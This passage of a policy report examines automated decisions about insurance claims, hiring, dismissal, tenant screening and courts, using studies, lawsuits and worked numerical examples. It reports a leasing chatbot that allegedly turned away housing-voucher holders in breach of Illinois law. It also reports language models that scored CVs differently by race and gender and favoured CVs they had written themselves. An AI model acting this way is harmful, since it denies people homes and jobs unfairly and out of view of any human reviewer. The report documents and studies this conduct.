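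An appeal can't help the farmer, because the insurer made no mistake under the contract. Protecting him means showing him, before he signs, how often the trigger would have missed a bad harvest in the past. These policies suit losses that track something measurable and customers who can survive a loss the policy fails to cover. They don't suit decisions such as whether a patient needs another week of rehabilitation, because no instrument measures that.

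### Letting software approve but not deny

Several American states have written this difference between approvals and denials into law. Since 2025, California has prohibited software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and a licensed clinician must make that decision. Texas followed later that year and Arizona in July 2026, with different wording. The reasoning, according to the health policy analyst Camm Epstein, quoted by Undark (2026), is that AI should make it easier to approve appropriate care but not easier to deny care that patients need.

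An invented example shows why the rule makes sense. An insurer receives 1,000 requests. Its software can safely approve 900 but can't reliably decide the other 100, half of which are for treatment the patient needs. A clinician's review costs $75 per request, or $7,500 for all 100. If the software denied all 100, it would wrongly deny 50 patients. If 11.5% of those patients appealed and all of them won, about six would get their treatment and 44 wouldn't. Leaving out the cost of treatment, the insurer would have saved about $170 for each patient who went without, which is less than almost any needed treatment is worth.

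The rule therefore follows from stakes and reversibility, at least for prior authorisation. But approvals can also do permanent harm, since an unnecessary back operation is harder to undo than a delayed one. Automatic approval is acceptable because two people have already considered the case: the doctor who recommended the operation and the patient who agreed to it. That protection is weak if the doctor profits from unnecessary operations, so an insurer has good reason to send such a doctor's requests to a human.

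Second, stakes and reversibility don't justify having a clinician review every denial. Software can reject a duplicate bill without hurting anyone, and the state rules sensibly focus on denials based on medical necessity. For small claims after treatment, Cigna's blood tests provide a better argument for using a clinician. Having to pay for a few minutes of a doctor's time discourages an insurer from denying claims just because few people will contest the denials.

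A rule about who signs the denial also leaves gaps. It doesn't clearly cover a program that decides how often to review a patient's stay. It doesn't apply when a company never answers, because nothing has been denied, though California's ban on delays helps in that case. And it doesn't help if the clinician approves whatever the software suggests, a problem researchers have studied in several fields.

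### What regulators have begun to measure

Insurance regulators spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to find out what insurers do. After surveying insurers about their use of AI, the NAIC developed questions that examiners can ask an insurer about its AI systems, and a group of states began testing them in 2026. CMS is piloting the collection of Medicare Advantage data by plan and type of service, and expects to require this data from all plans in 2027. Marketplace insurers will also have to start reporting denials made before treatment.

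Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.7% of all requests in 2024, but denial rates can be much higher for the care with the highest stakes. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that, in the inspector general's reviews, insurers denied 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals.

None of this would reveal how many unappealed denials were wrong. A regulator could find out fairly cheaply by having independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of them. If the sample had 400 cases and 20% were wrong, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. At $150 a case, the audit would cost $60,000. If the regulator audited denials that involved software separately, it could also see whether the software made the original clinicians' decisions better or worse.

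## Employment: hiring, dismissal and the same model at many employers

A wrongful dismissal normally does much more harm than a wrongful rejection. A dismissed worker loses an income she already relies on, and she may have to explain the dismissal at every interview afterwards. A rejected applicant has lost only one chance and can apply elsewhere the next day. But unlike a patient whose insurer refuses to pay, she usually can't appeal, and even if she could, someone else would have the job by the time she won.

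Hiring and dismissal also draw on different information. An employer knows little about an applicant and has to predict how she will do. It has months or years of records about an employee, who can also give her own account of what went wrong.

### Whether probation undoes a mistaken hire

Many employers start new staff on probation, during which the employer can easily dismiss them. A mistaken hire is therefore fairly reversible for the employer, which loses some wages and training costs, but it may not be for the person hired.

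Suppose an employer gains $10,000 from a hire who turns out well and loses $2,000 on one who doesn't. Hiring pays if the applicant's chance of success is above one in six. But an applicant who would have to give up a secure job might gain $6,000 if the new one works out and lose $12,000 if it doesn't, so she should accept only if her chance is above two in three. If her real chance is 40%, the employer is right to make the offer and she would be right to refuse it, but only the employer has seen her score. An unemployed applicant has much less to lose by taking the job.

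Probation doesn't help people the employer wrongly rejected, and the employer never finds out how they would have performed, a problem known as selective labels. But probation does give an employer a reason to set its software to reject fewer people, because the employer can try out applicants it has doubts about. A card issuer can learn about doubtful customers in a similar way, by giving them low credit limits.

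### An AI interviewer and a human decision

The largest recent experiment on AI in hiring, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), tested job interviews at a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 13,557 eligible applicants to a human interviewer and 40,103 to an AI voice agent that followed the same interview guide over the phone. The rest could choose between the two.

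Applicants who completed the interview took a test of language and reasoning. A human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job. The AI told applicants about this at the start of the call.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87.0 | 97.3 |
| Started the job | 56.3 | 66.2 |
| Still employed after a month | 46.2 | 54.2 |

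Only 15% of the company's recruiters had expected AI interviews to lead to more offers. Of the people who started work, about 82% in each group were still there a month later. The AI interviews therefore led to more hires who were just as likely to stay, which suggests that some suitable people had missed out on jobs because of the human interviews. The newest version, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

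The AI covered 6.8 topics on average, against 5.5 for human interviewers, who ended many more interviews early because an applicant seemed not to meet some requirement. It may also have mattered that recruiters had conducted the human interviews they scored, but not the AI ones. Recruiters gave fewer low scores to people the AI had interviewed, and relied more on the language test when deciding about them.

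The experiment supports letting AI collect information for a human who decides every case. It provides no evidence about letting AI reject anyone. The jobs were also unusual, with pay of roughly $280 to $435 a month in an industry where more than half the staff may leave each year, so staying for a month is a low bar. Jabarian himself thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. (He became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company after the study.)

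Of the applicants who could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a human. Their consent was more meaningful than a tenant's signature on standard terms, because they could have had a human interviewer instead. When applicants had no choice, 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7% had technical failures. In a later survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human, though only 14% of the people invited to take the survey completed it.

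*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that an AI interviewer can be fluent and still reward a speaking style unrelated to the job.

### When managers overrule a test

Humans who keep the final decision can also overrule good advice. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li examined this in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), using data from 15 companies that had introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. After a company introduced it, new hires stayed about 15% longer.

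Managers could still hire an applicant the test rated yellow when one rated green was available. Managers who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner than the hires of managers with similar applicants who followed the test more closely. If the exceptions had been made because managers noticed something the test missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better staff. This resembles the finding that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But length of stay is only one part of being a good employee, and a manager may reasonably prefer someone excellent who leaves after a year.

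In an experiment by Bo Cowgill (2020), cited by Jabarian and Henkel, an employer let software overrule human decisions about which applicants to interview. The candidates the software chose were more likely to accept an offer and more productive once hired. They still had to pass interviews with people, who could catch the software's mistaken approvals but not its mistaken rejections.

Employers now let AI do more of the judging in hiring. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes how online interviews without an interviewer are replacing face-to-face ones, and how algorithms now widely assess the answers. There is still little good evidence that software should make the final selection. The largest field study of 2026 shows what happens to applicants when software rejects them and humans rarely review the rejections, but it has no data on job performance.

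### Ten employers and one model

Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects people like her 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off, the chance is 30%, because they all make the same decision about her. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would not reveal the difference.

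*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured how close real hiring comes to either case. The study covered about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applicants were not recommended, and an employer was unlikely to consider them further.

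Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. The table compares this with a rough calculation that applies the average rejection rate to every position.

| Chance that every application fails | Four positions | Ten positions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 3% | 0.016% |
| Observed | 10% | 4% |
| One shared model | 41.8% | 41.8% |

Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and also found that more applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than would be if the decisions were independent, whatever the number of applications. One cause is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who plays badly because she slept badly is judged on those results by every client she applies to in that time. Also, 42 models served more than one company, so an applicant to two companies that shared a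 model could get the same score from both.

These rejections include correct ones as well as mistaken ones, though, and ten careful human recruiters would also tend to reject the same unqualified person. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and found that those employers' decisions looked independent. But the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally attractive, which removed the differences in ability that would lead employers to agree about real applicants. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the correlation comes from sharing a vendor.

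A simulation provides better evidence that the rejected people were employable, at least by the software's standards. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated people applying to a plausible range of positions. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

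Hiring decisions overall are probably closer to independent than the ones in these figures, since people also apply to employers that use other vendors or none. The average person in the data sent only 1.24 applications through pymetrics. The risk grows if a few vendors dominate. Bommasani and colleagues report that more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used the vendor HireVue by May 2023.

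### Why employers might share a model anyway

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers, even when it is more accurate than any recruiter. In an invented example of their result, two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is good. The firms are equally likely to choose first. Each firm's recruiter independently ranks the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. An algorithm available to both firms does slightly better, at 55%, 25% and 20%.

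| Chance that a firm hires the good candidate | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| It uses a recruiter | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| It uses the algorithm | 44.4% | 40.0% |

Each firm improves its chances of hiring the good candidate by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each has a 40.0% chance, compared with 41.3% if they had used separate recruiters. The firm that chooses second loses most, because it has to use a list that has already missed the good candidate once, when a separate recruiter might have spotted them.

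However, a shared model need not increase unemployment. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people end up without work. If employers work down one ranking until they have filled their vacancies, the third employer can still hire someone the first passed over, once the people ranked above her have jobs. This argument is weaker when the model applies a fixed cut-off, as pymetrics did, because an applicant with a score of 0.48 stays below it no matter how many rivals find work. It also matters who ends up without a job. A shared model can concentrate most of the bad luck on the same few applicants, whereas independent errors spread it across many.

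### Bias that averages hide

American regulators use a rough test for discrimination called the four-fifths rule. They may investigate if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of that of the group with the highest rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all the pymetrics positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test.

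When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. Results at another position can offset a failure in the average, but that doesn't help someone who applied only to the position that failed. The gaps appeared even though the software saw neither names nor CVs and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The researchers don't yet know the cause, according to Stanford (2026). The gaps don't prove that the software rejected better candidates, since nobody measured how the applicants would have performed. The data are also incomplete because about 60% of applicants didn't report their race.

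Language models read the CV itself, which gives them more chances to pick up irrelevant signals. Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly varied names and experience. Among candidates with similar qualifications, the models gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. The researchers estimated that this could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. That gap matters more when one model screens for hundreds of employers. As with the loan applications, a test that varies names may miss bias from an address or a school.

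*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), by Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, found that language models also prefer CVs they wrote themselves to human-written ones of similar quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Simple countermeasures cut the bias by more than half. Real employers, however, may combine a model's opinion with other information.

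An applicant can benefit from this preference without cheating or even knowing it. But the more employers use one model, the more applicants gain by learning what it favors. Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye studied a freelance platform that gave workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters matched the job postings better, and workers with the tool got more replies. After the tool was introduced, however, the link between a well-matched letter and a reply weakened by about half, and employers relied more on workers' past jobs. This shift protects employers from being misled by polished letters, but it makes it harder for people with little experience to stand out.

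Applicants can't hand a game to a chatbot as easily as a cover letter, but critics doubt that games predict success at work. Unexpected interview questions offer some protection, but an applicant can read from a script, which Jabarian and Henkel list among the challenges for voice agents. Supervised work samples would be harder to fake, but they cost more.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may decide whether people rejected by many employers can sue the company whose software those employers all used. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that employers using its AI tools turned down every one of his applications, more than 100 in all and some within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

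A hundred rejections do not by themselves prove that something is wrong. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that same independent chance, about 380 of every million people who applied 100 times would get no offer. To show discrimination, the plaintiffs need data on how the software treated different groups.

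Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the case continue on the theory of disparate impact (harm from a neutral practice). The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Private lawsuits like this one therefore matter more now.

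In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim. They had until 7 March 2026, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), and more than 15,000 joined. In June Workday failed to get the California-law claims dismissed, and in July Lin refused to let it appeal immediately against her ruling that job applicants can bring age-related disparate impact claims (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). On 14 September the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability.

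Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. The case concerns three features. Workday says that two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and sets them up for itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people.

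Whether Workday's customers shared one system is therefore both a legal and a statistical question. If the features vary as much as Workday says, a class action makes less sense and correlated rejection is less likely. Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't. Most applications fail at any employer, so the reports would look alike even if the feature made rejection somewhat more likely for older people.

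The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data Workday handed over didn't include it. Lin has not ruled on whether the software discriminates, and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Dismissal under the No Robo Bosses Act

California has passed a separate law on dismissal, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers discipline, dismissal and "deactivation", which means cutting a worker off from the app she gets work through.

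An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for any of these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must investigate independently and gather supporting information. A pre-enactment analysis by the California Legislature gives managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's output, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses as examples. If the reviewer can't find support for the system's output, or concludes that it is wrong, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use that output against the worker. The employer must also notify workers in writing after using such a system and may not punish them for exercising these rights. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law.

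To see what corroboration can achieve, suppose a system monitors 10,000 workers, 100 of whom have committed fraud. It flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, or 198 people.

| How the employer decides | Guilty workers dismissed | Innocent workers dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses everyone the system flags | 90 | 198 |
| Uses independent evidence that confirms 90% of the guilty and clears 90% of the innocent | 81 | 20 |
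| Uses evidence from the same data, which confirms all the guilty but clears only 10% of the innocent | 90 | 178 |

Most of the people the system flags are innocent, even though it correctly clears 98% of honest workers. A reviewer who checks independent evidence corrects nearly all of these mistakes, but one who consults the same data in another form corrects few. The evidence listed in the law can include the data the system used. For instance, witness interviews may include online customer reviews, and bad reviews may be why the system flagged a driver in the first place.

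The word "primarily" also limits when an employer must investigate. An earlier draft required an investigation whenever the system helped with the decision, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under the narrower wording, an employer can skip the investigation by claiming that the score was only one of several factors. The earlier draft also stopped employers from using customer ratings as the only or main data behind employment decisions. A version from March gave workers access to the data the system held on them (California Legislature (2026)), but a later summary doesn't mention this right. Without access to the data, a worker will find it hard to point out that the system has confused her with a colleague.

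The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the law. Its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, argued that employers are adopting AI to save money while "there are no safeguards in place to prevent harm to workers" (*California lawmakers try — again — to put restrictions on use of 'robo bosses'*). Newsom had vetoed a version in 2025. *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026), by the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that he considered one requirement overly burdensome and that the new bill asked only for notice after the fact. The bill as introduced also banned systems that try to predict workers' future behaviour, such as who is likely to resign or break rules.

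The law holds software to a stricter standard than supervisors, who may dismiss someone on a hunch without a second person investigating. Employers can fairly object to this, but a faulty system can flag workers across a whole company on the same day, whereas a bad supervisor affects one team. A $500 investigation is also cheap compared with several months' lost income, even if only one investigation in twenty saves a worker's job.

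The act doesn't cover hiring. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that, according to California regulators, existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring tools. But that law doesn't require anyone to look at an application before software rejects it. This difference between hiring and dismissal makes sense for a single employer, because fully investigating every rejection would cost far more than most rejections justify, but it makes less sense when one vendor's score can rule an applicant out of dozens of jobs.

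An employer could reduce that risk by having recruiters read a random 5% of the applications its software rejects. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, of which the software would reject about 1,000, so recruiters would read about 50. At ten minutes each, that would take about one working day. If the employer then hired the best of these applicants, it would also begin to learn how people its software rejects perform in the job.

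## Leases: tenant screening, and errors that cannot be put right in time

A job applicant can hardly disprove a low score on a recruitment game, but a renter can often show that an eviction record on her screening report is false. But American law gives the company that reported it 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more evidence during that time. In a busy rental market, someone else will probably have moved into the flat by then.

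### From court files to a score

Most American landlords use screening reports to choose tenants, according to the CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022). The eviction and criminal records in a standard report come from more than 13,000 courts, often through data brokers that may buy them in bulk and update them only occasionally.

Software can turn these records and the applicant's credit history into a recommendation by applying knock-out rules the landlord chooses, such as refusing anyone who earns less than three times the rent, or by using a score the screening company calculates with its own formula. SafeRent, one of the larger companies, sells a score that runs from 200 to 800. According to the *Amended Complaint* (2022) in a lawsuit against it, the landlord picks a minimum, such as 500, but can't change the formula. Some landlords also set a band just below the minimum, such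 as 450 to 499, and applicants who score within it commonly have to pay a larger deposit.

Suppose an applicant's true record would give her a score of 520, but her report includes a stranger's eviction case that lowers it by 80 points. The landlord sees a score of 440 and refuses her. If the same mistake had lowered her score by only 15 points, the landlord would still have accepted her.

These scores rest on weaker evidence than the ones lenders use. Only about 2% of renters have any rent payments in their credit files, so the formula mostly has to predict how someone will pay rent from how they repaid a bank, although many people pay their rent before their other debts. The CFPB knew of no independent public evidence that the scores predict who will be a good tenant. Few landlords could test this themselves, and one property manager told the agency that it had too few flats for a robust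 analysis.

### Records that belong to someone else

Lawsuits and research suggest that some companies have searched court files using only a surname and a first initial. If a file held one million eviction cases, 1% of people had the applicant's surname, and a tenth of those shared her first initial, the search would find about 1,000 cases. If only one person in 10,000 had her surname, it would find about ten. Also requiring the same date of birth, which perhaps one adult in 20,000 shares, would leave almost no false matches in either search, but courts don't always publish dates of birth.

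People with common surnames therefore face a higher risk, and a quarter of Hispanic Americans share 26 surnames. The three national credit bureaus had a similar problem until a legal settlement led them to require a match on name, address, and either date of birth or Social Security number. The new rule removed civil judgments and nearly half of tax liens from credit reports, with little effect on people's credit scores. Tenant screening companies didn't adopt the stricter standard.

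Even a record matched to the right tenant can mislead, because a report may show that a landlord filed for eviction but not that the tenant won. The CFPB cites a study of 3.6 million eviction records from 12 states in which, on average, 22% of a state's cases were ambiguous or false. Some states delete cases that no court resolved while others keep them, so two tenants with the same history can have different records.

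The 22% figure is for court files, and nobody has reliably measured how many screening reports contain mistakes. The agency also analysed more than 24,000 complaints, but these don't give an error rate because many renters never see their reports.

Checking a record is cheap. RealPage, another large screening company, disclosed in court that it paid a data broker 22 cents for court records and that checking them by hand cost $7. If a wrongful refusal costs a household $2,000, checking is worthwhile even if only one check in 285 prevents one. But the landlord chooses the screening company and the applicant usually pays for the report, so the company has little reason to compete on accuracy.

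### Staff who can't change the result

Much of the evidence on how landlords use scores comes from lawsuits. The *Amended Complaint* quotes a property manager as saying that staff send off the applicant's details, wait for a passing score and "really don't need to know anything else". The landlord Metropolitan told another applicant that it accepted no appeals and couldn't override the result. In a separate case, Legal Aid Chicago alleged that Hunter Properties, which runs more than 2,500 flats, refused anyone who had ever faced an eviction case, even if the landlord had withdrawn it or a judge had thrown it out.

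These examples may not be typical. Small landlords seem to prefer their own judgment, while large companies probably rely more on the reports. But where staff cannot change the result, a refusal is an automated decision even if a human sends the email.

### Thirty days is too long

When an applicant is wrongly refused a flat, the share of the harm that a correction undoes (*r* in the earlier cost formula) depends mainly on whether the flat is still empty. If another household is equally likely to take it each day it remains empty, the chance that it is still available after *t* days is e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average number of days it takes to let.

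| Time until the correction | Flats let in 7 days on average | Flats let in 60 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 87% | 98% |
| 3 days | 65% | 95% |
| 10 days | 24% | 85% |
| 30 days | 1% | 61% |

A correction after 30 days gives the applicant a reasonable chance of getting the flat in the slow market and almost none in the fast one.

She can't easily start the dispute earlier either. She may not know which screening company the landlord will use, and companies commonly compile a report only when a landlord orders it. An employer has to warn an applicant before rejecting her because of a background report, but a landlord only has to tell her afterwards, and the CFPB cites evidence that many don't. Even if she wins the dispute, another company may still have the same false record. An AI agent that applied for flats and signed leases for her would face the same problem. In October 2026,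 the CalMatters commentary *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* complained that rejected families still have little recourse.

When a single random mistake denies one family a home, another family gets it. But a false record can get the same household refused every time it applies, and at $50 per application, five refusals also cost it $250 in fees.

Because applicants compete for one flat, the rule for health insurers that software may approve but not deny is also less useful here. An insurer can approve one patient without refusing another, but when a landlord's software instantly approves the next applicant, the previous applicant's refusal can no longer be reversed.

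Any correction therefore has to come before the flat is let to someone else. A landlord could tell an applicant which record counted against her and hold the flat for three days, which would cost $150 in lost rent if the rent is $1,500 a month. That might be long enough for someone to check the record with the court. California, Maryland and Washington state have passed laws permitting reusable screening reports, which a renter can take to several landlords. She could then find and dispute mistakes before she starts looking, when a 30-day wait matters much less. However, these laws don't necessarily require landlords to accept the report.

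### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021. Her housing voucher, a public subsidy paid directly to the landlord, covered about 69% of her rent. SafeRent gave her a score of 324, and the landlord refused her application. SafeRent's 11-page report didn't explain how the company had calculated the score, according to The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024).

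She, another applicant named Monica Douglas and a local non-profit sued in May 2022. They argued that the score relied on debts unrelated to rent and ignored vouchers, which particularly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic voucher holders. Cohen Milstein, the plaintiffs' law firm, cites median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers in *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*.

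If the score ignored vouchers, it also served landlords badly. According to the complaint, housing authorities in Massachusetts paid landlords an average of $1,159 a month per voucher, while tenants spent $423 on rent and utilities. If such a tenant stopped paying for two months, the landlord would lose at most $846, rather than up to $3,164 without the voucher. In the earlier loan example, the lender's cut-off would rise from 17% to about 43% if someone else covered 73% of the loss.

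Fortune (2024) reports that SafeRent argued it wasn't liable because landlords made the final decision. The Justice Department disagreed. In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley allowed the housing discrimination claims to continue but dismissed a claim under consumer law.

The two sides then settled, so no court decided whether the scores were discriminatory. The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) states that the settlement is not an admission of fault. SafeRent agreed to pay $1.175 million into a fund, mainly for refused applicants, and up to $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers.

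The company also agreed that, for five years, it would stop giving landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for voucher holders. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024) explains that landlords still receive the underlying records, and that SafeRent can introduce a new score for these applicants only if an outside body, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, has validated it. Landlords who want a score for anyone else must certify that the applicant has no voucher.

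The settlement requires someone to read a voucher holder's file, but it came three and a half years too late for Louis to get the flat. It could also produce evidence the industry lacks if SafeRent calculated the old scores for voucher holders whom landlords accepted without seeing a score, then checked whether those with low scores paid their rent.

### Leasing assistants that turn people away

Some renters are turned away before they get a screening score. Open Communities (2024), a fair-housing group near Chicago, took up a complaint from Liz Richardson, who had used an AI leasing assistant on a property company's website. The group alleged that the assistant told people with housing vouchers that the company wouldn't accept the vouchers, although Illinois law forbids landlords to discriminate by source of income. Its six-month investigation found more than 100 automated replies turning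 people away, according to WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers*.

The group sued the landlord, Harbor Group, and its software supplier, PERQ, in September 2023, and they settled in January 2024. Evanston Now reports that Harbor, which has about 55,000 flats, agreed not to refuse voucher holders because of how they pay, and to report its voucher applications and denials in eight states for two years. PERQ accepted limits on its assistants' replies.

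A chatbot's discouraging answer can stop a prospective tenant from applying, even though it may not look like a decision. She gets no refusal notice and doesn't appear in the landlord's figures, so a human who reviewed every rejected application would never find her.

### The case for screening by software

Software can at least apply the same criteria to everyone. SafeRent has advertised its models as "eliminating reliance on judgment calls by the leasing staff", and those calls may be biased. A study by Anna Reosti, which the CFPB cites, found that landlords were more responsive to Black male applicants in places with strict anti-discrimination laws. This suggests that some landlords treat Black men worse where the law is less strict.

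*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that bias is easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. The leasing assistant is an example, because 100 written replies are better evidence than a tenant's memory of a phone call. The law firm Spencer Fane warns landlords that anyone can now test a chatbot remotely and anonymously. Outsiders can't test a private score as easily, and SafeRent let the plaintiffs' lawyers see how its models worked only on condition that they kept it confidential.

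Applying criteria consistently helps only if the criteria are good. If Hunter Properties refused everyone with an eviction case, it treated tenants who had won in court the same as those who had lost. Human landlords can be more flexible, and there is some evidence that many take a nuanced view of criminal records.

Automated reports are nearly instant, which helps a renter with a clean record who needs a home quickly. They also cost less to produce, but little of the saving seems to reach applicants. Screening companies rarely pay more than $1 for a credit report or court record, yet they charge about $25–35 for a screening report, and landlords typically charge applicants $40–59.

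Nobody seems to have compared how well software and people choose tenants, as the randomised experiment on car loans did for borrowers. A landlord who believes the software chooses better is therefore mostly trusting the company that sells it.

### Rents that look normal one at a time

RealPage also sells software that recommends rents. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants sued it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software helped landlords collude to raise rents. In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Five attorneys general can still seek fines, but not damages for their residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

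If such software raised the rent on 10,000 flats from $1,500 to $1,560 a month, the tenants would together pay $7.2 million more a year. Anyone who compared one of those leases with similar flats nearby would find nothing unusual, because the neighbours' rents would have gone up too. Human review of individual leases can't catch this, so lawmakers have to regulate the software itself. New York banned landlords from coordinating rents through it in 2025, and a California law in force since January 2026 restricts shared pricing algorithms more generally.

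### Renewal and eviction

A tenant who disputes her rent has more time than an applicant, because she already has the flat. In London, a tenant called David used AI to help challenge an increase of £17.92 a month. The tribunal rejected the increase and cut his rent by about $279 a month, according to *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026). If software sets the wrong rent at renewal, the tenant mostly loses money, which a tribunal can make the landlord return.

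Refusing to renew a lease does more harm than refusing an applicant, because the household loses a home it already has and perhaps a child's place at school. But the landlord has less need for a screening score, because it already knows whether the tenant paid. It can also start on the decision well before the lease ends, which leaves time for a person to check the account and hear the tenant's side.

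Eviction has the highest stakes, and part of the harm begins before a judge sees the case. Once a landlord files, a screening company may report the filing to other landlords even if the tenant wins. The CFPB cites an estimate that fewer than 3% of tenants facing eviction have a lawyer, compared with 81% of owners. Some large landlords already use software to screen applicants, collect rent and issue evictions. If the software misread a payment and filed a case automatically, the tenant could win in court and still struggle to find her next flat. A human should therefore check the account and contact the tenant before the landlord files anything.

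## Court proceedings: what AI judges have been shown to do

Courts decide contested evictions and many disputes that begin with a denied insurance claim, a dismissal or an unpaid loan. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, argues that this role makes judging different from other decisions. A government may use AI to work out someone's pension, but a court's final judgment is that person's last chance to challenge the result.

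That chance helps little if the court repeats the original mistake. Suppose an agency's AI wrongly cuts the benefits of 100 people, and they all go to court. A human judge who misses a fifth of such mistakes would leave 20 people without their money. An AI judge that learned from similar data might repeat 50 of the agency's mistakes and miss a fifth of the other 50, which would leave 60 people without their money.

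Strictly, Vos's argument covers only final judgments. But if a tenant can't afford to appeal, the first judgment is final in practice, so the argument also supports giving her a human judge at the first hearing, or at least an appeal she can afford.

Courts also make law for people outside the case. When an appeal court decides what a standard lease clause means, lower courts apply that reading to everyone whose lease contains it, whereas a lender's mistake about one borrower doesn't bind anyone else.

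### Seven parts of a case

A court's work includes very different tasks, and some mistakes are much easier to put right than others.

| Task | What a mistake does | Whether anyone can correct it |
|---|---|---|
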